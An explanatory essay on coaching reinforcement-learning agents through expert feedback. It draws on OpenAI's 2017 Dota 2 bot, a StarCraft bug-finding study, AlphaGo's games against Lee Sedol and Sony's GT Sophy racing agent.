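# Can human experts coach a learned agent that does not understand language?

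## What is coaching when the agent cannot understand words?

Coaching a learned agent means improving it using a human expert's observations of its behaviour. An agent is a program that observes a situation and acts in it as it learned to do in training. It may play a video game, steer a car or move a robot arm. Many such agents cannot process sentences. They receive numbers that describe the situation and return an action, so an expert who spots a mistake cannot just tell the agent about it. Someone has to turn the observation into a change to the agent's design or training. This is usually an engineer, who knows the learning system but may know little about the task.

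In August 2017 OpenAI showed a program of this sort that beat leading professionals at the video game Dota 2, played one-on-one. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) credits the program's improvement over four days of a tournament to self-play (practice against copies of itself) combined with small amounts of "coaching" (OpenAI's quotation marks).

People used the word "coaching" loosely that month. In SlashGear's *OpenAI's Dota 2 Bot Defeats World's Best Pro Player*, the OpenAI researcher Jakub Pachocki says "We've coached it to learn just from playing against itself", which is close to the opposite of help from an expert. The Verge's *Did Elon Musk’s AI champ destroy humans at video games?* counted the engineers' advance choice of items and techniques as coaching. The word better fits OpenAI's work during the tournament week, when the engineers changed the training in response to what an expert's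 play or remark revealed.

### The game and the agent

The full game of Dota 2 has two teams of five, but the 2017 program, or "bot", played only a one-on-one duel in the middle of the map. Both sides controlled the same character, Shadow Fiend, as Dot Esports reported. Each base keeps sending out small soldiers called creeps, which walk towards the enemy and fight whatever they meet. Towers guard the way. According to *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (Peng, 2018), a player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower. Landing the killing blow on a creep earns gold, which buys items. Shadow Fiend's characteristic attack, the raze, is a burst of damage at a set distance. Good players also "creep block" at the start by walking in front of their own creeps to slow them down, so that the first fight takes place nearer their own tower.

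OpenAI's bot received input features rather than the image on the screen. Input features are the quantities that make up an agent's view of its situation. The bot's features described the characters, the creeps and the nearby terrain, and OpenAI intended them to cover the same things a human player can see. The bot then chose an action, such as moving somewhere, attacking a unit or using an item. The rule that leads from features to action is the policy. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) defines the policy, for a later system, as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. A neural network computes that function, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights.

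Reinforcement learning sets the weights by trial and error. The agent plays, at first more or less at random. A reward function, a formula that the engineers write, scores what happens; for the Dota bot it gave credit for winning and for simpler things such as health and killing blows on creeps. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that actions which led to more reward become more likely in similar situations, and the agent plays again. Because an action may pay off only much later, the algorithm works with a sum of future rewards,

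r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

In self-play, the agent practices against a copy of itself. The copy improves as the agent does, so the practice stays hard without anyone arranging it. The method worked well. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), the OpenAI researcher Szymon Sidor recalls that a colleague spent about three months hand-writing a bot with rules like "if you see a creep, attack it". A reinforcement learning bot beat it after a week or two of engineering.

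An expert could tell the hand-written bot's author that it was mishandling some situation, and the author could add a rule. Peng notes that the bot could improve only in this way. This was still an advantage over the learned bot, which had no list of rules to add to.

### The early magic wand

On Monday 7 August the professional player Pajkatt lost to the bot two games to one. In the game he won, he bought an item called a magic wand unusually early. According to DotaCoach's *Magic Wand*, the wand stores a charge whenever a visible enemy nearby uses an ability, and its owner can spend the charges to restore health and mana, the resource that abilities consume. Each raze the bot cast nearby in plain view could therefore add a charge to Pajkatt's wand. He lured the bot into a fight and then healed himself. OpenAI said the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but had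 never played anyone with an early wand.

It had never done so because the engineers, rather than the policy, decided what to buy. They had approved a few dozen item builds, which are orders in which to buy things, for use in training, and had picked one of them for matches. In self-play both sides shop from the same approved list, so early wands, which were not on it, were missing from the agent's training distribution, the mix of situations it meets in training. Training had pushed the weights towards attacking when the fight looked favourable, and no loss to an opponent with an early wand had ever pushed them back.

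A coach could have warned a human player in one sentence: "Watch out for the early wand." The bot's policy had no input for that warning, because it took in a fixed set of features about the match, none of which held advice. An engineer could have encoded the words as numbers and added them to the input, but that alone would not have helped. The policy had learned only from games and scores, and no reward had ever depended on those numbers, so it had not learned how to respond to them.

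So the engineers added Pajkatt's build to the approved list. Berner and colleagues write that, in the later system, varying the items in training exposes the agent to enemies who use them. Copies of the bot could now carry early wands, lure each other into fights and heal, and a copy that misjudged such a fight lost reward. Pajkatt had shown the engineers the problem, but nobody had to work out how to play against a wand, because the agent had to learn that through self-play.

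A remark by another professional, Sumail, hints at an answer. After playing the bot on Thursday, he pointed out that it had learned to cast razes from where its enemy could not see it. The engineers had not known why this was useful. It helps because a wand gains no charge from an ability cast out of its owner's sight, a rule Gamepedia lists in the item's version history. The bot had learned the same rule through play. Monday's change may have led the bot to do this, but OpenAI does not say when the habit first appeared.

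The idea of a program that could learn Pajkatt's lesson from a sentence is much older than the Dota bot. At a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program he called an advice taker, and the proposal was published in 1959. McCarthy and Minsky described it as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. The program would store its knowledge as statements in a formal language and deduce the immediate consequences of anything new that someone told it. If someone told it that a wand restores health, and that a player who can restore health may survive a fight he seems to be losing, it could conclude that a wounded opponent with a charged wand is a poor target. McCarthy expected the person giving the advice to need little or no knowledge of how the program worked. With the Dota bot, almost everything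 depended on that knowledge, and Pajkatt's win helped because someone at OpenAI knew that the approved list existed and that the wand was missing from it.

### The rest of the week

Around one o'clock on Wednesday the team tested its newest bot and found that it lost a lot of health in the first wave of creeps. This looked like a fault, and the engineers considered going back to an older version. But the bot played superbly afterwards, and they realised that it was baiting its opponents. The other bots it faced in training had responded by becoming aggressive, which hurt them. More self-play removed the odd opening, because the bot learned to counter the trick and it stopped working. That took time, and the professional Arteezy was due at four. As a stopgap the engineers combined two bots, with Monday's version playing the first wave and the new one playing the rest. They finished twenty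 minutes before Arteezy arrived, and he lost all ten games.

After Arteezy's matches, the team also updated the separate component that handled creep blocking, and the bot's TrueSkill rating rose by one point. More training before Sumail's match on Thursday added two points.

TrueSkill, a rating system for games developed by Microsoft Research, represents each player by two numbers, an estimate of average skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. The larger the gap between two players' skill estimates, the likelier the stronger one is to win. The win rate that a given gap implies depends on how the system is set up. For the later Dota system, Berner and colleagues equate a gap of about 8.3 points with winning 80 per cent of games. If the 2017 ratings used a similar scale, which is unclear from OpenAI's account, improvements of one or two points would be real but small, since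 a bot one point ahead would win about 54 games in 100 and a bot two points ahead about 58.

Neither figure isolates the effect of the wand change, since one covers the creep-blocking component and the other covers additional training of every kind. OpenAI's account gives no win rate against early wands before or after the change. The rating would also have been a poor measure, because OpenAI computed it from games between bots, where a weakness that no bot in the pool exploits doesn't lower the rating. The weakness Pajkatt exploited with his wand was of this kind, so the ratings would not have shown it on Monday morning.

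Results against people are no easier to interpret. Sumail lost six games to Thursday's bot and called it unbeatable, then won two of three games against Wednesday's. The difference might reflect a day's progress in the bot, but it might equally reflect the practice he had just had, and three games are very few. The bot that beat the former world champion Dendi on Friday won 60 per cent of its games against Thursday's version, but this too is a comparison between bots.

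The bot was also improving quickly before any professional played it. On 8 July it barely managed its first win against a semi-professional tester, and a month later it was beating professionals. OpenAI describes the rise in its rating over the whole project as surprisingly linear, and lists new features, better algorithms and larger scale among the causes. The bot would therefore probably have improved somewhat between Monday and Thursday without coaching. To measure how much Pajkatt's game contributed, the team would have had to train two copies for the same time, one with his build on the list and one without, and play both against early wands. The team had other priorities, with professionals arriving every day or two. The week is weak evidence about how much of the bot's strength came from coaching, but it is good evidence that one game with an expert can expose a gap that an enormous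 amount of self-play had left open, and that fixing the gap can take little work once an engineer understands it.

The gaps were not all closed by the end of it, as a public event at the tournament made plain. OpenAI invited players to beat the bot by any means they liked, and over more than 1,000 games they found three kinds of exploit:

- **Creep pulling.** The player repeatedly drew the bot's newly arrived creeps into chasing him, until dozens of them were trailing him around the map and the bot's tower fell by attrition.
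- **Orb of venom and wind lace.** This pair of items gave the player a large advantage in speed at the start, enough for a quick first kill. He then needed one more.
- **Early razes.** Several strong players killed the bot at the first level by landing three to five razes in a short time, which takes a lot of skill.

OpenAI expected the repairs to resemble the one it had made for Pajkatt. That seems right for the two items, since they form a build and can go on the list. Creep pulling is harder to add because it is a behavior, so someone would have to produce a training opponent that does it. The early razes fit least well, because both sides in self-play had razes from the start. The bot had presumably met the attack already, but not from opponents who executed it so well.

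Andreas Theodorou, a games researcher at the University of Bath, told The Verge that the offbeat wins suggested the bot was not flexible enough. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, countered that once the bot had learned these strategies, it would not fall for them again. Both claims can be true, because Brockman's depends on the bot encountering the strategy again in training, which an engineer had to arrange in Pajkatt's case. OpenAI acknowledged that this kind of patching would not carry over to the five-player game, where it would need a system that could handle strange situations it had never seen.

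### From the expert to the agent

The experts around the 2017 bot supplied information by commenting on its play, beating it, and acting in its place.

Sumail's observation about the razes was a comment. The great advantage of a comment is that it can include an explanation, but the explanation has to be right, and someone has to find a use for it. The engineers learned something new about the game from Sumail's comment, but as far as OpenAI's account goes, it changed nothing in the bot. The engineers' own first reading of Wednesday's opening, that the bot had got worse, was also a comment, and acting on it would have meant discarding a better player.

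Pajkatt beat the bot. A win shows that the bot has a weakness, even if the player has no theory to explain it, and the record of the game contains at least one way to expose that weakness. The record does not show which feature of the game mattered. Pajkatt's item build was unusual enough to stand out, but after a subtler win the engineers might have had to guess.

When an expert acts in the agent's place, the expert's moves become training data. Brockman told Y Combinator that he had trained a network to imitate recorded games by expert players, a method called behavioural cloning. The network copied what the experts did but not what they were trying to achieve. It would zigzag down the lane as though blocking creeps when there were no creeps behind it. Brockman got it to block fairly reliably, and a colleague then improved it with reinforcement learning until, according to Brockman, it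 had the best creep block anyone had seen. His account seems to conflict with OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the announcement made on the night of the Dendi match, which states that the bot did not use imitation learning. Perhaps the cloned version was never used on stage, or perhaps the announcement referred only to the main policy.

What the expert supplies reaches the agent by one of a few routes, and the engineer generally chooses which. Pajkatt's win could have reached the agent by any of them.

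One route is to redesign the agent by changing how it is put together or which decisions the policy makes. Joining two bots on Wednesday was a crude redesign. To deal with the wand, the engineers could have written a rule that overrode the policy and made the agent retreat from any opponent who carried one. They could also have let the policy choose its own items. It might then have discovered the early wand for itself, but it would have had much more to learn.

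Another is to change the input features. An agent can respond to something it does not observe only through that thing's effects. For a time, OpenAI Five, the later five-player system, had no input for areas under bombardment. OpenAI (2018) reports that it learned to walk out of these areas once its health was falling, but not to avoid walking into them. If the 2017 bot's features had left out the opponent's items, adding wands to its training could have made it warier of every opponent without making it better at telling which ones had a wand.

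A third way to coach the agent is through its reward function. OpenAI trained creep blocking with a separate reward, and the main bot's reward for kills and last hits also encoded a human view of good play. A version of the bot rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly and reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best one-on-one bot. The most literal way to turn Pajkatt's lesson into a reward would have been to penalize the bot for fighting an opponent with a wand, but that would also have discouraged fights it should take, such as those against an opponent whose wand has no charges.

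The engineers gave the agent extra training without changing its design, features or reward. This changes what the agent practises on, and the change can be narrow or broad. Adding one item build is narrow, and it requires knowing what went wrong. At another point in the project, a test player was consistently beating the one-on-one bot, so the team increased the random variation in its training games, in such things as the characters' health, speed and starting level. The player then began to lose. This broader change did not require knowing how he had been winning, and OpenAI does not mention any diagnosis.

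## Can experts tell what a learned agent is doing wrong?

When Pajkatt beat the Dota bot, it took a fight it should have avoided because its training had not included early wands. The remedy was to add them to the list of approved items. Pajkatt exposed the symptom and knew enough about Dota to explain why the fight was a bad one, but identifying the cause and the remedy required knowing about the list, which he had presumably never seen.

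Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, using terms from software engineering. A failure is a visible decision that a knowledgeable person judges inadequate, and a fault is the erroneous reasoning behind it. They add that finding a fault is necessary for fixing it but may not be sufficient, just as a doctor may identify a disease but have no cure. "Necessary" may be too strong, since OpenAI made a broad change to the Dota bot's training by adding random variation, and this apparently worked without a diagnosis.

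Experts can usually suggest a correction, but only to the agent's action. A driving instructor watching a self-driving car can say that it should have braked sooner. The engineer has to fix whatever made it brake late, which could be a sensor that picks up pedestrians late, a reward that penalises slow journeys too heavily, or training in which nobody ever stepped into the road. Each cause needs a different repair, but the instructor sees the same late braking in every case.

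Sometimes the agent is only part of the cause of a failure. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals review failures of clinical AI the way surgeons review deaths and complications. It notes that harm may come from how a clinician read the output, or from the interface or workflow, rather than from a simple error by the model. It therefore recommends that reviewers classify the failure and track the corrective action as separate steps.

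It can also be hard to tell whether the agent has a fault at all. Many policies choose actions partly at random, so one bad action may be due to chance rather than habit. Cabrera (2021) describes the same problem for AI systems in general. Developers sift through thousands of failures, many of them one-off errors, and when they think they see a pattern, they still have to look for more evidence of it. A strange action may also not be a failure. OpenAI's engineers, for example, at first mistook the 2017 bot's baiting for a fault.

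### Game players looking for bugs

A group at Oregon State University has tested whether people who know a task, but not machine learning, can find an agent's faults. Its method adapts the after-action review, a debriefing procedure the U.S. Army devised to assess human decisions. In the AI version, AAR/AI, a facilitator explains the task and the agent's objective. For each decision, the assessor then goes through what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what to learn from it. In earlier studies by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants said the procedure helped them organise their thoughts, but those studies had no comparison group that worked without it.

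Khanna and colleagues made that comparison with 65 people who had at least ten hours' experience of real-time strategy games and had never taken a class in AI. The participants watched a reinforcement learning agent play a simplified game built in StarCraft II. Each side buys buildings that produce soldiers, which march down two lanes towards the enemy's bases. The three types of soldier are marines, banelings and immortals, and each type beats one of the others and loses to the third.

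This agent chose its purchases by looking ahead. One neural network ranked the possible actions, a second predicted the state of the game after a pair of moves, and a third estimated each side's chances of winning. The agent kept its own 20 best-ranked actions and the opponent's 10 best-ranked replies, predicted the resulting states, and repeated the process on a smaller scale for one more round. It then chose the action with the best predicted outcome, assuming the opponent also played well. Participants saw a diagram of part of this search, with the predicted states and the estimated chances of winning.

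The diagram contained ten bugs. The researchers had chosen them from the agent's predictions that were objectively wrong, and had exaggerated those that were hard to notice. In one, the agent predicted that the enemy would have two immortals in the next round, although the enemy had a single building that could produce only one. In another, the agent predicted a chance of winning of over 99 per cent after one purchase and 0.1 per cent after an almost identical one.

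A coin flip assigned 33 people to AAR/AI and 32 to a comparison group. Both groups saw the same diagram and had to say what the agent had just done. The AAR/AI group also had to say why they thought it had done that and what they would change. They had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and they could label the problems they found.

On average, the AAR/AI group found 23.3 per cent of the bugs, a little over two, and the comparison group found 8.0 per cent, less than one. Khanna and colleagues write that AAR/AI participants were "almost six times as likely" to find any particular bug, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. The average share of bugs found was about three times as high. The AAR/AI group also spent more time on the task, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time rather than from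 better questions.

Both groups submitted many reports that were scored as false alarms. Participants in the AAR/AI group submitted about 13 reports each, and those in the comparison group about 6. The proportion that counted as correct was 17.9 per cent with AAR/AI and 11.6 per cent without. These figures probably understate participants' accuracy a little, because repeat reports of the same bug lowered the score, as did reports of real weaknesses that were not among the ten. The agent lost the game that everyone watched, so it may well have had other weaknesses.

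An engineer who received these reports would still have had to do a lot of sorting, even though two conditions made the faults easier to spot. The bugs broke the rules of the game, so players could recognise them without much strategic skill. A legal but poor plan would have been harder to judge. The agent also made explicit predictions that people could check. A professional looking for faults in the 2017 Dota bot would have had no predicted wand or health bar to inspect.

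Task knowledge helped one participant, P111, spot an error but not explain it or fix its cause. P111 noticed that a predicted state had three more living marines than the state before it, though nothing had happened to account for them. Under "why", P111 wrote, "I'm not actually sure why, other than a misprediction." P111 suggested changing the number of marines back to three. But "a misprediction" only restates the symptom, and correcting the number would have fixed one box in the diagram without changing the network that filled it in.

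More recent work aims to help people find the cause of an agent's mistake by letting them question the system. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a tool that replays a joint mission from the human's and the agent's viewpoints side by side. A language model answers questions about the replay, using a log of events and a document about how the agent works. In the paper's hypothetical example, a person notices that the agent kept chopping wood after there was enough for the whole house, and asks which phase of its decision tree it was in.

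That question has a definite answer because someone built the agent as a decision tree, with phases that the document can describe. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning need not have phases. A language model could still explain the needless chopping fluently, but the user would have little to check the explanation against. To find out whether such explanations help, researchers would have to plant or identify faults in a learned policy and count how many faults people find with and without the explanations, as Khanna and colleagues did for the review procedure.

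### AlphaGo's critics

The people in that experiment were competent players judging a flawed agent. Some of the world's best players critiqued AlphaGo, a program that Google's AI company DeepMind built to play Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround the most territory. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another, the value network, to estimate the chance of winning from a position. A search program used both networks to look ahead.

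In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, though Fan won two of five faster, informal games. Go experts who studied the formal match found errors in AlphaGo's play, particularly a lack of awareness of the board as a whole. According to CNRS News, experts thought Fan had led for much of the match and that a stronger player such as Lee Sedol would have won comfortably. DeepMind's engineers agreed that the version Fan played would have lost to Lee.

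In March 2016, Lee played a newer version and lost four games to one. DeepMind's Aja Huang later estimated that the new version was three to four stones stronger than the old one, meaning that the old version would need that many extra stones at the start for an even game. Notes on his talk appear in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a forum thread started by the user wineandgolover. The experts may therefore have been right about the October program, but their criticism was out of date within five months, which rarely happens with a human player.

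DeepMind also took Fan on as an adviser after his defeat, to provide what MDWiki's *Fan Hui* calls a "sanity check" on Go theory. The team needed his knowledge of the game. Julian Schrittwieser, one of its engineers, had started playing Go only when he began working on AlphaGo. When he and David Silver, the lead researcher, answered questions from the public on Reddit in October 2017, they passed some of those about Go to Fan.

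Someone asked whether AlphaGo would agree with a famous move from an 1846 game. Fan replied that it might well play quite differently, because players in 1846 did not use komi, the points that compensate White for moving second, whereas AlphaGo always played with a komi of 7.5. A Go historian or an engineer could each have supplied half of that answer, but Fan could give all of it because he knew the game and something about how the program worked.

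It is harder to say how much Fan's advice changed AlphaGo. Someone on Reddit had heard that the team steered training towards weaknesses people had found, but Silver denied it, saying "we never guided AlphaGo to address specific weaknesses". An adviser can help in other ways, such as by telling engineers whether a strange move is worth worrying about.

### Strange moves and bad moves

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's famous move 37 was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opposing one, in a position where most professionals would not have considered it. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who was commentating, called it creative and unique, although people often recall it as a move that experts first took for a mistake. The professional An Younggil thought it "rare and intriguing", but he also admired Lee's reply and believed that control of the game changed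 hands several times afterwards. AlphaGo's win does not prove that move 37 was good, but it makes it hard to argue that it was a blunder.

Move 167 of the same game is a clearer case of experts misreading AlphaGo's play. It seemed to give Lee a chance to fight back, and commentators called it a blatant mistake. AlphaGo was trained to win by any margin, so it would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by twenty points. An Younggil suggested that such a slack-looking move might be better understood as "a declaration of victory". Silver made the same point on Reddit about other moves that looked bad, which he thought were bad only for a player trying to maximise the score.

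The commentators misunderstood the agent's objective. Their mistake had little to do with their skill at Go, since they could probably see that the move gave up points. An engineer who knew nothing about Go could have explained the objective to them.

AlphaGo did blunder in the fourth game. Lee was losing when, at move 78, he wedged a stone into the centre of the board. Gu Li, another leading professional, called it a "divine move" and said he had not foreseen it. AlphaGo answered badly at move 79, when it still estimated its chance of winning at 70 per cent. The estimate did not fall sharply until move 87. The program then played a run of very bad moves and eventually resigned.

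When AlphaGo lost a game to Lee Sedol, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, first said its error was at move 87 and then corrected this to move 79, according to Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go*. AlphaGo's position had visibly collapsed eight moves after the decision that led to the collapse. Hassabis said of the cause after the game, "We're not sure what happened yet." Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) reports that he hoped the loss would help the team identify weaknesses it needed to address.

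David Ormerod, who was covering the match for the website Go Game Guru, suggested that AlphaGo's search had missed an important continuation. A search like AlphaGo's saves time by ignoring continuations that look unpromising, and occasionally it ignores one that matters. Ormerod also recognised the bad moves from move 87 onwards as typical of programs that search in this way. He could tell that the moves were bad because he knew Go, but he could suggest a cause only because he also knew how Go programs fail.

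Huang discussed the blunder in his talk at the end of June. His slide, reproduced in the forum notes, lists two explanations with a question mark after each. The right answer may have been too deep in the search for AlphaGo to find, or the value network may have been trained on too few similar positions. According to the slide, the latest version has fixed the problem anyway. The note-taker had the impression that DeepMind had mostly just trained the program more.

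DeepMind seems to have fixed the blunder without establishing its cause. That is fine if the only aim is for AlphaGo to play this position correctly, but less satisfactory for anyone who wants to know whether similar blunders remain, because the two possible causes would lead to blunders in different kinds of position. If the search was too shallow, AlphaGo is at risk in positions where the right answer takes many moves to work out. If the value network lacked examples, the risk is in unusual positions, even when the answer is short. A member of Huang's audience was right to ask how many more holes of this kind the network had.

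### When the agent is stronger than the expert

These games suggest an argument for listening to experts less as an agent improves. Suppose a position offers two sensible moves, of which one is right. The expert picks the right one with probability *e* and the agent with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the probability that it is the expert is

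*e*(1 − *a*) / [*e*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *e*)]

An expert who is right 80 per cent of the time would be right in about 73 per cent of disagreements with an agent that is right 60 per cent of the time. That share falls to half when the agent is as good as the expert, and to about 17 per cent when the agent is right 95 per cent of the time. At that point, an engineer who acted on every complaint from the expert would mostly be training the agent to play worse.

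The argument's weak point is that it uses one value of *a* for every position. A learned agent's accuracy can vary enormously between positions, in ways that have little to do with what people find difficult. If the agent is right only 30 per cent of the time in one kind of position and the expert is right 95 per cent of the time, the expert will be right in about 98 per cent of their disagreements there, however strong the agent is elsewhere. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that KataGo, a superhuman Go program, loses to adversarial programs that even amateurs can beat.

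AlphaGo's fifth game against Lee may contain a milder example. Between moves 48 and 58, the program played a sequence in one corner that let Lee take the lead. Redmond wondered whether it had missed the "tombstone squeeze", a standard trick that Go players learn as a pattern. Working it out from scratch takes a long calculation, so a strong professional could immediately see what a powerful search might overlook. AlphaGo recovered and won, so someone who knew only the result would have had no reason to examine that corner.

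An expert's complaint about a superhuman agent is therefore best treated as a lead to investigate. The agent's confidence doesn't show whether the expert is right, since AlphaGo was confident both when it played the sound move 167 in the second game and when it blundered at move 79 in the fourth. A better test is to play on from the disputed position many times with each side's preferred move, the agent's and the expert's, and compare the results. But if the agent plays both sides, it may also miss the reply that refutes its move, so the expert or another program may have to play the opponent.

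The AlphaGo team knew about such lapses before the Lee match. Silver said on Reddit that the program sometimes suffered from "delusions", in which it misjudged the board for many moves. The team was tempted to correct them by building in more knowledge of Go, but it had the most success using less human knowledge and more reinforcement learning. In Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, Silver describes a set of 100 delusional positions. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, eventually judged all of them correctly, which he credits to the general training process rather than to work on those specific positions.

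This is evidence against asking Go experts how to fix an agent, at least in a game whose rules a computer can simulate perfectly. It is much weaker evidence against asking them what the agent gets wrong. The 100 positions were useful because the team could test each new version on them, and an overall win rate might not have shown whether the delusions were gone.

### Knowing without being able to say

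Experts often cannot explain the judgements they are surest of. A Go professional may feel that a group of stones is weak before finding the sequence that captures it, and an experienced driver may slow down for a pedestrian without being able to say what revealed the pedestrian's intention. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. It was an obstacle for builders of Go programs from early on. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a programmer would have to formalise the principles of good strategy or design a program that learned, and that in Go those principles were "more qualitative and mysterious" than in chess.

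AlphaGo took the second approach. Before any self-play, it learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs from about 30 million positions in their recorded games. Those players never had to state a principle. Whatever they knew about weak groups and good shape affected where they put their stones, and the network could learn some of it from those moves.

Tacit knowledge is most useful for noticing symptoms and showing what the agent should have done instead. An expert who cannot explain an error may still point to the moment it happened and play a better move, provided that he acts well in that situation himself. An engineer can then test the alternative in that position, but still doesn't know which other positions the lesson applies to. If a professional places a stone one line to the left of where the agent did, the reason might be a weakness nearby or a fight on the other side of the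 board, and a single example is consistent with both.

Pressing the professional for a reason can help, but the professional may give a tidy rule that did not guide the move. An engineer who builds that rule into the agent will then get behaviour that the professional would not endorse. It is safer for the engineer to change the position slightly, by strengthening the nearby group or removing the distant fight, and ask whether the professional would still play the same move. Answering requires only the kind of judgement that the professional already makes well.

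Putting a problem into words may also help people find it. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, AAR/AI participants whose labels used concepts from the game, from arithmetic or from AI tended to find more bugs, with correlations of about 0.5. Labels that only numbered the problems showed no such correlation. The causation could run the other way, since someone who understands a bug will find it easier to name. In either case, a label such as "battlefield counting issues" is more useful than "problem2" because an engineer can infer from it what other errors to look for.

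## How does a reported error lead to a redesign of the agent?

On 2 July 2021 four copies of GT Sophy, a reinforcement learning agent, raced four of the world's best players of the PlayStation driving game Gran Turismo Sport and lost 86 points to 70. On 21 October an improved version raced the same drivers on the same tracks, in the same cars, and won 104 to 52. Sony AI, the research company within Sony that built the agent, had 111 days between the two events to find out what had gone wrong. Its *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces three faults seen on the track to their causes and describes what the engineers changed.

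### The July defeat

Ten times a second, the agent in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) received numbers describing its own car, roughly the next six seconds of road, and the position, speed and acceleration of nearby cars. It then output a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake. Its reward function gave points for progress along the track and for gaining ground on opponents, and deducted points for such things as leaving the road or hitting another car.

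The agent was already faster than any human on an empty track. In time trials, which Gran Turismo's *Race Together* dates to the last days of June, it lapped the Circuit de la Sarthe in 193.1 seconds, compared with 194.9 for Igor Fraga, a former winner of the game's Nations Cup. So its loss in the July event had to do with other cars.

There were three races, with ten points for a win and one for last place, and the final race at Sarthe counted double. Copies of the agent won the first two races and together led the humans by 40 points to 38. At Sarthe the humans came first, second, fifth and seventh.

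### Three faults

One of the agent's cars, Sophy Jaune, spun off the road on lap 6 at Sarthe. The engineers found the reason in the telemetry, the record of what the car did. Each July agent had two policies, one for driving alone and one for traffic, and switched between them depending on whether other cars were close. Jaune switched in the middle of a corner. The solo policy had entered the corner fast, and the traffic policy, which normally took that stretch on a more cautious line, could not control a car arriving at that speed and in that position.

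The solo policy could presumably have finished the corner at the same entry speed, so slowing the car down would have made the agent worse without removing the fault. However, a driving coach would probably have said that the car went into the corner too fast.

The engineers had used two policies because they could not make the traffic policy fast enough to compete. They replaced both with a single deeper network. It had four layers of 2,048 units (the small calculating elements of a neural network), while each old network had two layers of 3,072. The new network took longer to train, but it became as fast as the old solo policy and could also race in traffic. The engineers adjusted the mix of training situations so that it practised enough solo driving and enough racing.

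The agent still switched versions in the October race at Sarthe. Wurman and colleagues report that it began with a version that coped well with the crowded start and changed to a slightly more competitive one after 2,100 metres. The engineers had chosen that point beforehand and could test the switch there, whereas in July the traffic had determined where it happened.

The agent's slowness in pursuit was harder to explain. For most of the Sarthe race, the best-placed Sophy sat about a second behind the second human, although its qualifying lap had been nearly 1.5 seconds faster than the humans'. After the spin, Jaune was alone at the back and drove the fastest lap of the night. This suggested that having a car ahead slowed the other agents, even when it was too far away to pose a danger. The engineers built a test with an opponent about 60 metres ahead, and the agent slowed down there too.

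They then examined the experience replay buffer, a store of recent driving from which the training algorithm draws its examples, and found very few cases of an opponent between 30 and 75 metres ahead. They also concluded that the agent was relying too much on one input, a signal that some car was within 75 metres in front. The signal was the same whether that car was 5 metres away or 70. In training the car had usually been close, so the network had presumably learned to drive cautiously whenever it received the signal.

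The agent did not need this signal. If *d* is the distance to the car ahead, the signal is just

*f* = 1 if *d* ≤ 75 metres, and 0 otherwise.

Any driving rule that uses both *f* and *d* can be rewritten to use *d* alone, so deleting *f* doesn't limit what the agent could in principle do. However, it does change what the agent learns easily, because a network can learn to respond to an on-off signal like *f* more easily than it can learn how caution should decrease with the distance *d*.

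The engineers deleted the signal and the matching one for cars behind. They also added training scenarios in which the agent had to catch an opponent 30 to 70 metres ahead. I would guess the scenarios mattered more than the deletions.

With enough practice at that range, slowing down for no reason would have reduced the agent's reward, so it would have had an incentive to use the distance even if the signal had remained. Without that practice, it would have had to extrapolate from what it had learned at other distances. Sony AI does not report testing the two changes separately.

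The last fault appeared on the final lap. Sophy Orange took second place by using Tomoaki Yamanaka's slipstream, the pocket of air behind a fast car where a follower meets less resistance. Yamanaka then used Sophy's slipstream to take the place back. His pass was skilful, but according to the logs, the agent had braked and made it easier.

The engineers also rebuilt this situation as a test. The training data again had too few relevant cases, this time partly because opponents were too slow to challenge the agent once it had overtaken them, so it had hardly ever had to defend a place. The team trained a series of better opponents and made sure that they drove properly, because their driving affected the agent's own. Wurman and colleagues found that an agent trained only against the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, and one trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive.

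The reward function was another possible cause of the braking. It penalised the agent for any collision, whoever was to blame, and simply raising that penalty at Sarthe had made the agent very timid. The team also made small changes to the rewards before October, so better opponents may not be the only reason for the bolder driving.

An expert might instead have criticised the agent's decision about when to pass. Wurman and colleagues write that the agent still had weaknesses after the October win, including that it took the first chance to pass on a straight, which sometimes left the opponent enough road to pass it back. "You went too early" might have been good advice to Sophy Orange, but it would not have led anyone to examine the braking.

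### Choosing which version to race

Better training did not improve every version of the agent, because reinforcement learning keeps changing a policy even after its average performance has levelled off. One saved version might be slightly better at slipstream passes and the next slightly worse at a chicane, a tight sequence of bends. Wurman and colleagues found that success on a slipstream test went up and down during training, even with their best settings. The engineers therefore needed tests to choose among thousands of saved policies and to check that their repairs had worked.

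The team added "slowdown" tests on every track to measure whether a policy lost speed unnecessarily when an opponent was far ahead. Another new test imitated Yamanaka's pass and checked for timid driving and braking. The team discarded policies that failed it.

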